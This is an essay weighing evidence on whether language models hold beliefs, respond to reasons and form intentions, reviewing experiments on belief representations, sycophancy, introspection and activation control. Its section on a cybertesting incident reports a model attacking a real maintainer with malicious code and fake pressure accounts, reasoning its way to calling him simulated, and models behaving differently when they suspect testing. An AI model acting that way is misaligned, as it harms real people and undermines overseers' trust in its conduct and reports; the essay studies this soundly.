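For an interpretationist, being able to predict a model's choices from one number is a large part of what it means for the model to have a belief. A representationalist would want someone to find the state behind the number and show that changing that state changes the model's decisions. Smolin and Wilder didn't try this. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything.

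Their results are less informative about control. A hospital program could calculate a risk of 15% from a fixed formula and compare it with whatever threshold the doctor enters. It would get a perfect score on their test, since one number would predict everything it did. But no new information could change the formula, so on Kearl's account the program would have no more control over its estimate than a thermometer has over its reading. An experimenter could distinguish a language model from this program by adding a note that the blood pressure readings came from a broken machine and checking whether the model stopped relying on them.

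The experiment gives some evidence about control over decisions. Payoffs are practical reasons, and the strongest models changed their decisions roughly as the payoffs required, while the weaker ones often didn't. The test is more precise than Porter's with the self-driving car, because the right answer to each prompt followed from the model's own probability. However, the decisions were only answers to multiple-choice questions and were not used to screen patients.

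A model would control the belief itself only if its probability responded to epistemic reasons. Smolin and Wilder compared different patients rather than changing one fact about the same patient, so their results can't show which facts affected the probability. The profiles listed household income along with age and diabetes, so a model that assessed every patient's kidneys from income alone could still give perfectly coherent answers to all 16 prompts.

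## Which reasons change what models believe, say and do

To find out which facts a model treats as reasons, an experimenter has to change them one at a time. A change in the model's beliefs would be evidence that it can recognise reasons (receptivity), and a change in its actions would be evidence that it can act on them (reactivity). Changes in what it says are harder to interpret, because people often say things for reasons unrelated to whether those things are true.

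### Paris or New York

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, told models falsehoods, such as that the capital of France is New York, and varied where each falsehood supposedly came from. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt contradicted it. The model reasoned in writing before giving its answer, and the researchers measured how strongly it represented each city along the way:

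1. At each step of the reasoning, every layer of the model produces an internal state, which is a long list of numbers.
2. The researchers copy one of these states into a separate run of the same model, where it replaces the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". The model then continues the text.
3. If the continuation mentions Paris, they count the state as containing Paris. They try several places to insert each state, and one mention is enough.
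4. The share of states that contain Paris is the "belief dominance" of Paris. They do the same for New York and subtract.

$$\text{BDDiff} = \text{BD}(\text{Paris}) - \text{BD}(\text{New York})$$

Suppose they check 150 states, and 45 of them contain Paris while 78 contain New York. The two scores are 0.30 and 0.52, so the difference is −0.22. A positive number means that the true answer dominates, and a negative number means that the false one does. These are the median differences over 300 questions for Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with the French capital standing in for all the questions:

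| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| "Your memory for facts is unreliable" | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| New York is a city | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The capital is New York, according to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The capital is New York, according to Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The capital is New York (no source) | −0.35 | 0.21 |
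| The same, with an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The same, with an instruction to defer to the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The reliability of a source is an epistemic reason, and both models responded to it in the right direction. But Gemma gave it an odd weight. A Reddit post saying that New York is the capital of France moved the median by 0.67, and crediting the claim to an encyclopedia instead moved it by another 0.18. Only a little of the Reddit post's effect came from the words "New York" appearing, which moved the median by 0.11. Most people who read that claim on Reddit would still think the capital is Paris. Llama was harder to move, and the true answer stayed ahead in every row.

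### Evidence, command or pretence

The instruction to defer to the user had a larger effect than the change of source. In Gemma, the median was 0.48 lower with this instruction than with the instruction to trust its own knowledge. The instruction to defer could have worked in at least three ways. The model may have taken it as evidence that the user is more likely to be right. The model may have taken it as a command, which gave it a practical reason to answer "New York", whatever the truth. Or the model may have taken it as an invitation to pretend, and reasoned about a fictional world in which New York is the French capital.

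The prompt's wording suggests a command or a pretence, because it told the model to treat the user's input as absolutely authoritative "regardless of any internal knowledge" and gave no reason to think the user was well informed. The one prompt that was plainly about accuracy told the model that its memory for facts was unreliable, and this lowered Gemma's median by only 0.03. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because that prompt didn't suggest another answer.

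A second task gives clearer evidence. The models read sentences such as "Gary envied Bill because he was rich" and said who "he" was. In some prompts, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues told the model to pick the reading that made no sense to it. The measure's median for Gemma was −0.02 with this instruction and 0.11 with an instruction to pick the plausible reading. Calling a reading senseless is not evidence that it is correct, so the measure must partly reflect the answer the model is preparing to give.

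Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues allow for this by defining belief broadly, as a representation that arises in response to an input and guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it to be true. That definition covers acceptance as well as belief. Their results are good evidence about what guides a model's answers, but weaker evidence about what the model takes to be true.

The experimenter could add a step, withdrawing the instruction to defer after the model has reasoned under it and then asking for the capital again. If the instruction had worked as evidence, some doubt about Paris should remain, but if it had worked as a command, the model should go back to answering Paris at once.

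### Changing the state and leaving the words alone

The representations also affected the answers. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues looked for a point in the model's reasoning where they could decode the answer it would later reject, but not the one it would choose. They added the state from that point to later states at regular intervals, stopping just before the final answer. They checked whether this shifted the gap between the model's scores for the two answers towards the rejected one.

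The model's preference shifted toward the intended answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the direction, compared with 50% by chance. These figures include cases where the final answer stayed the same. For example, if Paris led New York by 3 points before the intervention and by 2.5 afterwards, that counted as a success, although the model would still answer "Paris". But the intervention could also change the final answer when the researchers kept the written reasoning exactly the same, and adding noise or unrelated states had no similar effect.

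That result bears on List's first counterfactual, what the agent would have done without the state, because the experiment changed only the internal state and not the text. It also shows that a model's written reasoning doesn't determine its answer, since the model can name either city after the same reasoning.

The models could also report on these states to some extent. Each model read 30 prompts labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been in its own activity. It then labelled other prompts without being told what the labels meant. The two models got between 42% and 54% right, where guessing would get 33%. Where the two models' states differed, each predicted its own labels better than the other's. When the researchers inserted a state that encoded the false answer, Gemma gave that answer the highest label 47% of the time, up from 17%.

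This is a better result than Blandfort and Pawar found when they asked models about their habits, perhaps because the state is present while the model answers and its habits are not. But the accuracy is modest, and Odoj's metacognition requires correcting one's thinking as well as monitoring it. The evidence for correction is weaker. Llama followed instructions more closely when the two answers were about equally dominant in it. When told to defer to the user, it adopted the false answer in 53% of these high-conflict cases and 39% of low-conflict ones. When told to trust itself, it adopted the false answer in 7% of high-conflict cases and 11% of low-conflict ones. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues suggest that Llama may be detecting the conflict and adjusting to it. But an instruction may simply have more effect when neither answer is much more dominant than the other.

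### Whether a model ought to be coherent

Saying that Gemma gave a Reddit post too much weight assumes that there is a right amount. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether such standards apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fail to meet a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

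Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a model has beliefs depends on how developers trained it. Beliefs, unlike imaginings, are defective if they are false, even when they are useful. After pretraining alone, a model's internal states are supposed to help it predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world would serve that purpose if it predicted the text best. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. They also see no reason to demand that it be coherent, since it learned from text full of contradictions. But if developers then reward truthful answers, the model's states can acquire truth as a standard and become beliefs.

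They admit that the link to truth may be loose, because human raters can reward only what they *think* is true. Raters also reward answers for being helpful or concise. If a state's purpose comes from what training rewarded, many states in an assistant may have several purposes, and being true is only one of them.

To say how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking it "Is it the case that $p$?" and comparing the probability of all the ways of agreeing, $as(p)$, with that of all the ways of disagreeing, $ds(p)$:

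$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose an assistant is asked whether a folder has a backup. It gives "yes" a probability of 50%, other ways of agreeing 10%, ways of disagreeing 15%, and irrelevant replies 25%. Its credence, or degree of belief, is the probability of agreeing (0.60) divided by the total probability of agreeing or disagreeing (0.75), which is 0.80. If it is asked in the same way whether the folder has *no* backup, its credence might be 0.40. The two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

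An argument by the philosopher James Joyce explains why this is a fault in anything that aims at truth. One common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the distance between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it and adds up the results. Lowering both of the assistant's credences by 0.1 makes it more accurate whether or not there is a backup:

| | Inaccuracy with 0.8 and 0.4 | Inaccuracy with 0.7 and 0.3 |
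|---|---|---|
| The folder has a backup | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| The folder has no backup | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the world is like. The argument gives a model that aims only to predict text no reason to have coherent credences.

Coherence concerns beliefs held at the same time. Receptivity is more closely tied to how beliefs should change, and the usual standard for that is Bayes' theorem. If the assistant's credence in a good backup is 0.8, and a certain warning appears after 10% of good backups and 80% of bad ones, seeing the warning should lower its credence to

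$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.33.$$

An assistant that went from 0.8 to 0.79 would have moved in the right direction, but by much less than the warning warranted.

Hofweber and colleagues think this standard did not yet apply to the models of 2024, because it was unclear what could count as evidence for them. When developers retrain a model or edit its weights, the change happens to the model and is not its response to a reason. This describes retraining well but is less convincing for a model that reads a backup log and changes its answer within the same conversation. Hofweber and colleagues say that people get evidence both from perception and from what others tell them, and a user who types "the backup failed" is telling the assistant something. An agent that restores a file to test the backup comes even closer to gathering evidence.

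In related work, they and others trained a model from scratch on artificial data whose incoherence they could control. They report that the model's probabilities tracked this incoherence, but that existing methods of updating a model's beliefs fall far short of the Bayesian ideal.

### Saying what the user wants to hear

The method of asking "Is it the case that $p$?" assumes that the model answers sincerely, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it would fail for a model that could lie. People often change what they say for practical reasons without changing their beliefs. For example, if Nadia wants to go home, she might tell her manager that the backup worked even if she doesn't believe it did. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, could be similar, since a model that has learned to please has a practical reason to agree.

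The MASK benchmark looks for this kind of mismatch by comparing a model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question. Suppose an assistant says, when asked neutrally, that last night's backup failed. If its system prompt then forbids giving clients bad news, and it tells a client that the backup worked, the pressure has changed its statement.

It is harder to show that the belief did not change. The neutral answer comes from a different context, and Gemma's results suggest that a line in the prompt can change a model's internal states as well as its words. A better test would give the assistant, while it is still under pressure, a decision that depends on the truth, such as whether to run a second backup. An assistant that says the backup worked and then runs another is probably lying. If it doesn't run another, it may have come to believe what it said, or it may be acting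 in line with the lie.

The measurements by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues don't settle this. When Gemma or Llama gave the false answer, that answer had usually dominated its internal activity too, so there was no sign of a model internally favoring "Paris" while answering "New York". But a person about to lie also has the lie in mind.

Even when a question is neutral, a model may answer a different one. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but when X was false, the models gave it only 48.3% of the time, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions. In their written reasoning, the models often checked whether X was true. When X was false, they answered correctly in only 25.1% of cases where they made this check, compared with 75.8%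 where they did not.

The models were responding to a genuine epistemic reason, but it bears on whether the claim is true, not on whether the user believes it. This is nearly the opposite of sycophancy, because they corrected the user when they should have agreed. Forbidding them to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims to 80.7%, and requiring them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. So they could mostly answer the question about the user's belief, but tended to mistake it for a question about whether the claim was true.

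The user's wording also affected accuracy. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims was at least 73% when the user claimed to be 0% to 80% confident. It fell by 18 to 48 percentage points when the user claimed to be 100% confident, perhaps because a false claim made with certainty invites correction.

These experiments concern what models say about users' beliefs, not about the models' own beliefs. But in any test that compares two answers from the same model, an experimenter should check that the model interpreted both prompts as the same question before concluding that it hid its belief.

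### The maintainer who was real

Practical reasons should also affect what a model does. The strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested changed their decisions roughly as the payoffs required. The Gemini models that Gu and colleagues tested could state the best way to guard four servers but failed to follow it. The decisions in both studies were part of a test and affected nobody, whereas an incident in July 2026 involved real people.

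The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that this did no real-world harm.

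The model had called the maintainer a "persona", as if the maintainer were part of the exercise. In its first account of the incident, AISI could not say how far the model had believed that it was in a fictional test. If the model did believe this, it was mistaken about the facts and might have stopped if it had known that the target was real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without internet access. On long tasks, software has a model periodically summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words like "persona" with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the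 model continue the task from each version of the summary and also asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with all 16 additions, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs. If it had a 10% chance of holding back in each run, the chance of it continuing in all 25 would be $0.9^{25}$, or about 7%, so evidence that the target was real probably had little or no effect on what it did.

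The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and the attacks fell to three of 25 runs.

### Did it see the reason?

If a correct answer to a direct question counts as recognising a reason, Mythos 5 was receptive to the harm but did not react to it. It would be like Matilda, who admits she ought to go to her injured mother but keeps waltzing.

But Fischer and Ravizza's test concerns the mechanism that produced the act, and a different mechanism may produce the answer to a question. The written reasoning is better evidence of what the model recognised while it was attacking. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs in the replays contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The rest show no sign that the model took the harm into account, though it may have done so without writing it down. In those runs the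 model looks more like Todd and Tognazzini's Tony, who can't see your pain as a reason, except that Mythos 5 could recognise harm as a reason when asked.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have taught the model to respect limits more reliably when it answers questions about its situation than when it is in the middle of a long, difficult task. They couldn't test this because they had no access to details of the training. If they are right, experimenters can't find out whether a model controls its attacks just by asking it about them.

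The explicit instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, which complicates the verdict. It shows that the model could do otherwise in response to at least one reason. If reactivity is "all of a piece", as Fischer and Ravizza claimed, then the model could also have stopped because of the harm, and in each attack it failed to use a capacity it had. But Mele's example of Fred, who would leave his house only if there were a fire, shows that such a capacity may give an agent little control.

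A simpler explanation would also fit the pattern, namely that the system aims only to complete its task. Such a system would respond to an instruction not to attack, because the instruction changes what counts as doing the task properly. It would ignore whether the maintainer is real, since that changes only who gets hurt. The system could still have a good deal of control over its actions, but it is less clear that it would pass the moderate standard, which requires receptivity to at least some moral reasons. That would depend on whether its answers to direct questions count.

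The three runs in which the model attacked despite the instruction look worse than they are, because the instruction appeared in a summary of the model's own work, where it contradicted other statements. People normally set the limits of a task in the system prompt or the user's message. Even so, a contradiction about whether to attack a stranger is a good reason to stop and ask.

### Believing what the task requires

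When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave bad reasons. In 90% of its answers, it mentioned that the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding tool and inferred that the exercise's designers had planted it, though many human programmers have such a file. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must be solvable, so the target must be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the target was the intended solution. It also cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026.

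Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion made it acceptable to carry on. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from Anthropic did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning".

The one-sidedness is suggestive but not conclusive. The maintainer was real, so the only possible wrong answer was "simulated", and a model that gave this answer more often had more occasions to give bad arguments for it. A better test would be to ask about a second stranger whose account was of no use for the task. If Mythos 5 judged that person correctly on similar evidence, the need to finish the task would be the most likely explanation of the difference. Mythos 5 also said more often that the maintainer was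 simulated as it continued with the task, although the available evidence did not support this, which points to the same explanation.

If the researchers are right, the model resembles Odoj's Gregory, who hates cooking and so asks for more proof that chicken is dangerous than he would otherwise need. A practical reason would have influenced the model's belief, or at least its stated belief, by changing which arguments seem good enough. Unlike sycophancy, which might leave the belief unchanged, this would affect the belief itself. On McHugh's account, it would also reduce the model's control over its belief, because a process that can explain away 16 pieces of evidence is no longer very receptive to epistemic reasons.

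### Holding back for the right reason

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but in the replays five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions. So the gap between what models say and what they do depends partly on which question the experimenter asks.

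Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. They recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and which reasons its written reasoning mainly gave when it didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
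| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but only Opus 5.5 seems to have held back because of the harm. An agent that gives up because it can't open an email account isn't responding to the interests of the person it meant to attack, so GPT-5.5 might do worse if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8's figure may also be too low, because it usually reached its text limit before the exercise ended. The last column depends on the models' written reasoning, which may leave out the reasons a model acted on.

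Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs, and recognised the purpose of the test 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so although its attacks broke the rules of the exercise, they may be weaker evidence of what it would do to a real person.

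Whether a model holds back because of the harm or because of the test hardly matters to whether it has control in general. A driver who slows down only when he sees a police car still controls his car. But the police car and children crossing the road are different reasons to slow down, and to find out whether he responds to the children, we would have to observe how he drives when he thinks nobody is watching.

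## Whether models form intentions that produce their outputs

On most accounts of action, an agent controls an act when a prior intention or plan brings it about. Suppose Nadia has decided to delete a folder. If she presses the delete key because of that decision, she controls the deletion. If her sleeve catches on the key just before she presses it, she doesn't control the deletion, even though she intended it and the result is the same.

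A language model produces its answer one token at a time, so it might have no plan. To have something like an intention, it would need a state that settles its output in advance, and changing that state would have to change the output. Some philosophers also require an agent to be able to distinguish what it meant to do from what merely happened. Researchers have looked for both the state and the ability.

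### Settled before the first token

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared a post-trained model with its base model, which had only been pretrained, using prompts that left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The prompts covered eight domains, from sports to philosophers, and the researchers sampled 50 answers to each prompt from each model. In every domain, the post-trained model repeated the same topic much more often than the base model did, and named fewer topics overall.

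G. and Lindsey conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before its first token. This is true in the sense that the prompt alone nearly determines which topic will appear. But the model could still produce that topic without planning it, just as someone who always says "pizza" when asked for a food may have nothing in mind until they reach that word.

An earlier study of how Claude writes poetry, which G. and Lindsey cite, is better evidence of a plan. The model had settled on the last word of a line before it wrote the words leading up to it. When the researchers replaced the planned word, the model often wrote a different line that led to the new word. List's first counterfactual requires this kind of dependence. Zhang and colleagues didn't reliably find it in the small model they tested, even though its answers were settled early.

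### When the text departs from the plan

If a model has settled on pizza, its answer should go less smoothly when somebody else makes it begin with "Haggis is". Text that someone else places in the model's own turn is called a prefill. To measure its effect, G. and Lindsey used entropy, which expresses how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With only two possible tokens, each with a probability of 50%, the entropy is 0.69. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, the entropy is 0.20. If one token is certain, the entropy is zero.

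They placed "Haggis is" after the open question about food and also after a request to describe haggis. In all eight domains, the post-trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open question than after the request. The base model showed the opposite pattern, presumably because naming haggis narrows down what could follow an open question. Both models saw the same prompts, so the wording alone can't explain the post-trained model's higher entropy.

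Post-trained models are also three to four times less uncertain when they continue their own text than when they continue text from elsewhere. Some of this difference arises because the other text, such as web pages, is very unlike a model's answers. In a fairer test, G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions, then gave every model all the answers to read. Each model was least uncertain, as measured by entropy, on its own answers. The gap was absent in the smallest models, with about 2 billion weights, and grew with size. In OLMo 3, it was absent after pretraining and appeared after the first stage of post-training.

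G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, but part of it may be a much simpler response to how surprising each token is. The surprise of a token is $-\ln p$, so in the example above, the likely token has a surprise of 0.05 and the unlikely one 3.0. Models represent internally how surprising the latest token was, and when the researchers increased that representation, entropy rose. A model's own text consists mostly of tokens it considered likely, so its entropy could be lower on that text even if it didn't recognize the text as its own. Surprise doesn't explain the whole effect, because in the chat format the post-trained model's entropy fell even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as it expected. G. and Lindsey don't know how the model determines that a text is its own.

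### "Did you mean to say that?"

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked models directly whether they had meant an output. The test, on models from Anthropic, where he works, goes like this:

1. The model reads a sentence, for example about a painting that hangs crookedly, and has to say which word it thinks of.
2. Lindsey fills in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread".
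3. He asks the model whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Models usually deny that they intended the word. They could do this by rereading the sentence and inferring that "bread" is an unlikely answer, or by using an internal state left over from when they first read it. To find out which, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity when it was about to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while it read the sentence, which is called injecting the concept.

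He used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, and another model judged whether each reply disowned the word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" less often when he had injected the concept of bread beforehand. The drop was larger than any produced by injecting an unrelated concept, so disturbing the model didn't alone explain it. Injecting bread after the prefill, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word appeared, not just when the model answered.

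Lindsey had supplied both the word and the thought, but when the model accepted the word, it invented a reason why the sentence had made it think of bread. In one case it called its explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

An apology such as "Sorry, typo" is evidence about control only if it depends on what the model was about to do. In this experiment, the model's answer did depend on an earlier internal state, but the injection may have changed the model's associations with the sentence rather than its plan for what to say. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence, but it could have done so even if its associations had changed. The experiment also can't show that such a state normally produces the model's words, because a person supplied the word.

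### Changing the plan or changing the question

G. and Lindsey ran a related test on Llama 3.1 70B. The model answered a question and then reported whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token, which it can use when processing later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored results for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis" without changing the text.

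Before the replacement, if the answer began with a prefill about haggis, the model correctly reported the prefill with a probability between 56% and 99% in the five domains tested. After the replacement, that probability fell below 1% in four domains and to 16% in the fifth. In all eight domains, the replacement could also make the model disown an answer it had chosen freely, at least with some timings.

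On one interpretation, the stored results are the model's intention, which the replacement changed. But results copied from "Describe haggis" also contain the information that someone asked about haggis. The model might have approved the haggis answer because it now seemed to fit the question, as it would to any reader who misremembered the question. Swapping the stored results between two runs of the *same* open question, one about to answer "pizza" and the other "sushi", would distinguish the two explanations.

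The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the stored results only when it needs to report on a prefill. This comparison doesn't use the representations that track surprise and entropy. When the researchers applied only the part of the change that lay along those representations, the verdict stayed the same, but applying the rest of the change had the full effect. A model can thus react to text that isn't its own through one mechanism and report it through another, so a failure to report a prefill doesn't show that the prefill had no effect.

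### Thinking about aquariums for a reward

Alston counted picturing a pink elephant among the things people can just do. Lindsey tested something similar by telling models to copy a sentence and write nothing else while thinking about aquariums. He measured how closely the models' internal activity on the copied words resembled the pattern for aquariums.

In every Claude model he tested, the resemblance was stronger than for unrelated words. It was weaker when he told the model *not* to think about aquariums, but in most models it was still stronger than for unrelated words.

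The results with Opus 4.1 were very similar when he replaced the instruction with an incentive, telling the model that it would be rewarded, or punished, if it thought about aquariums. This reward is a practical reason for being in an internal state, like Alston's $500 million for a belief and Kavka's $1 million for an intention. It seems to work where theirs fail, but the model only has to have aquariums in mind, which most people could easily do for money. It doesn't have to believe anything about aquariums or intend to visit one.

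Lindsey also tried prompts that mention the word without asking for anything. Saying that aquariums do or don't exist made much less difference, or none. The same was true of "I often think about aquariums" and its negation. A prompt that promised the model a reward if *the user* thought about aquariums also failed to produce the effect, even though it used nearly the same words as the prompt that worked. The effect therefore depends on whose thinking earns the reward.

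He suspects a fairly ordinary mechanism, in which the instruction or incentive marks a word as worth attending to. Models could have developed it to talk about a topic when asked. In the older models, the aquarium pattern lasts until the final layer, as if the model were about to say the word. In Opus 4.1, it fades before then and has essentially no effect on the output. Keeping something in mind without saying it would be useful for planning, but nothing the model did in this test depended on the aquariums. The test is therefore evidence that models have some control over an internal state, but not that they form intentions that produce their actions.

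### Raising a score without knowing what it measures

Most of what happens inside a model doesn't correspond to a concept with a name. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrowed neurofeedback, a method in which people watch a display of their own brain activity and learn to change it. They showed each model up to 256 sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's own internal activity in a chosen direction, and then asked the model to imitate one of the labels.

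The model's activity shifted as requested when it wrote its own sentence, and also, though much less, when the researchers supplied a random one. The model controlled its activity best along directions with a clear meaning, such as the one separating moral from immoral behaviour, and along those where its activity varied most.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model can infer that label 1 goes with kind sentences and write one without any access to its own activity. Even when the researchers supply the sentence, the model may have prepared a kind one of its own, and its activity may reflect that sentence instead. Lindsey raises the same objection and says it also applies to his aquarium test. The objection weakens the case that models control their activations, but it would support the idea that they form plans, because the activity would reflect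 a sentence the model had prepared but never wrote. Aoki and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but didn't test it.

A stricter test required the model to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and raise a score after each, without being told what the score measured. The experiment covered four models, three sets of sentences and five depths, with 120 statistical tests on the models' activity and on their own descriptions of the sentence. The result moved in the rewarded direction in 45 of these tests, but the effects were small and inconsistent.

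Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, compared both kinds of test. They used 42 scores, most of them hard to guess from the text, on scales where 100 points cover nearly the whole normal range. When models could choose their sentences, Gemma 4 31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5 27B by 11. But both models moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they had probably learned which sentences worked, which an outsider could also learn. When the sentence was fixed, seven of ten models showed no control. For the other three, scores differed by only 0.4 to 1.8 points between instructions to raise them and instructions to lower them.

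These small effects matter a good deal for monitoring a model's activity, but they are little evidence about whether it controls its outputs. A driver can intend to brake without controlling any particular neuron, and few people could learn within 30 attempts to raise an unexplained score computed from their brain activity. Models do better with things they can name. Baldelli and colleagues describe a study by Kowalski and colleagues in which almost every model, when asked to think about a named concept, made that concept easier to detect in its activity.

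### Mostly apples

In another of his tests, Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms when he injected nothing. The model said it had noticed something before it named the concept, so it can't have worked out from its own words that a thought had been injected.

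In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found that detecting that a concept had been injected and identifying the concept were different abilities.

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
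| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |
| False alarms when nothing was injected | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

When the models guessed the wrong concept, they named common, concrete and pleasant things. If they had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "music" for trumpets. In Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer and correct ones often much later. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it detected the injection almost as often, but with injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that correct answers come mostly from the injection pushing the model to talk about the concept.

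Even Qwen's ability to notice injected thoughts is less reliable than its false-alarm rate suggests. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had an injected thought as to say that it had one itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of its coherent answers, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the question about its own thoughts at that layer, so a tendency to say yes to strange questions explains some of the effect but not all of it.

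This doesn't fully carry over to the test with "bread". In that test, injecting the concept that matched the prefilled word had a larger effect than injecting an unrelated one, so the content must have mattered, at least for checking whether the thought and the word agreed. The test also worked best at a different layer of Opus 4.1, which suggests a separate mechanism. Lederman and Mahowald cast more doubt on the explanations a model gives after accepting the word.

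Psychologists call such invented explanations confabulation, and people produce them too. Lederman and Mahowald compare their models with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own choices. An experiment by Petter Johansson and his colleagues resembles the "bread" test even more closely. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and many then explained what they liked about the face they had rejected.

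These people controlled which photograph they pointed to, even though their explanations for the choice were unreliable. Similarly, a model that invents a reason for saying "bread" may control what it says on other occasions, but its explanation can't be the evidence for that.

### Somebody said it, but was it me?

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, argues that language models don't introspect at all, however accurate their reports may be, and gives three reasons.

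The first is that introspection takes time and needs a subject who persists through it. Different computers may process successive turns of a conversation, and in Zakharova's view only the written record connects them. The results on prefills complicate this. Lindsey changed what a model said about an earlier turn by altering its internal states while the text stayed the same, as did G. and Lindsey. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also changed a model's reports by inserting a state without changing the text. Zakharova could reply that in ordinary use the same weights would compute the same states from the same text, so the states add nothing to the record. But the record alone doesn't determine the states, because a different model reading it would compute different ones.

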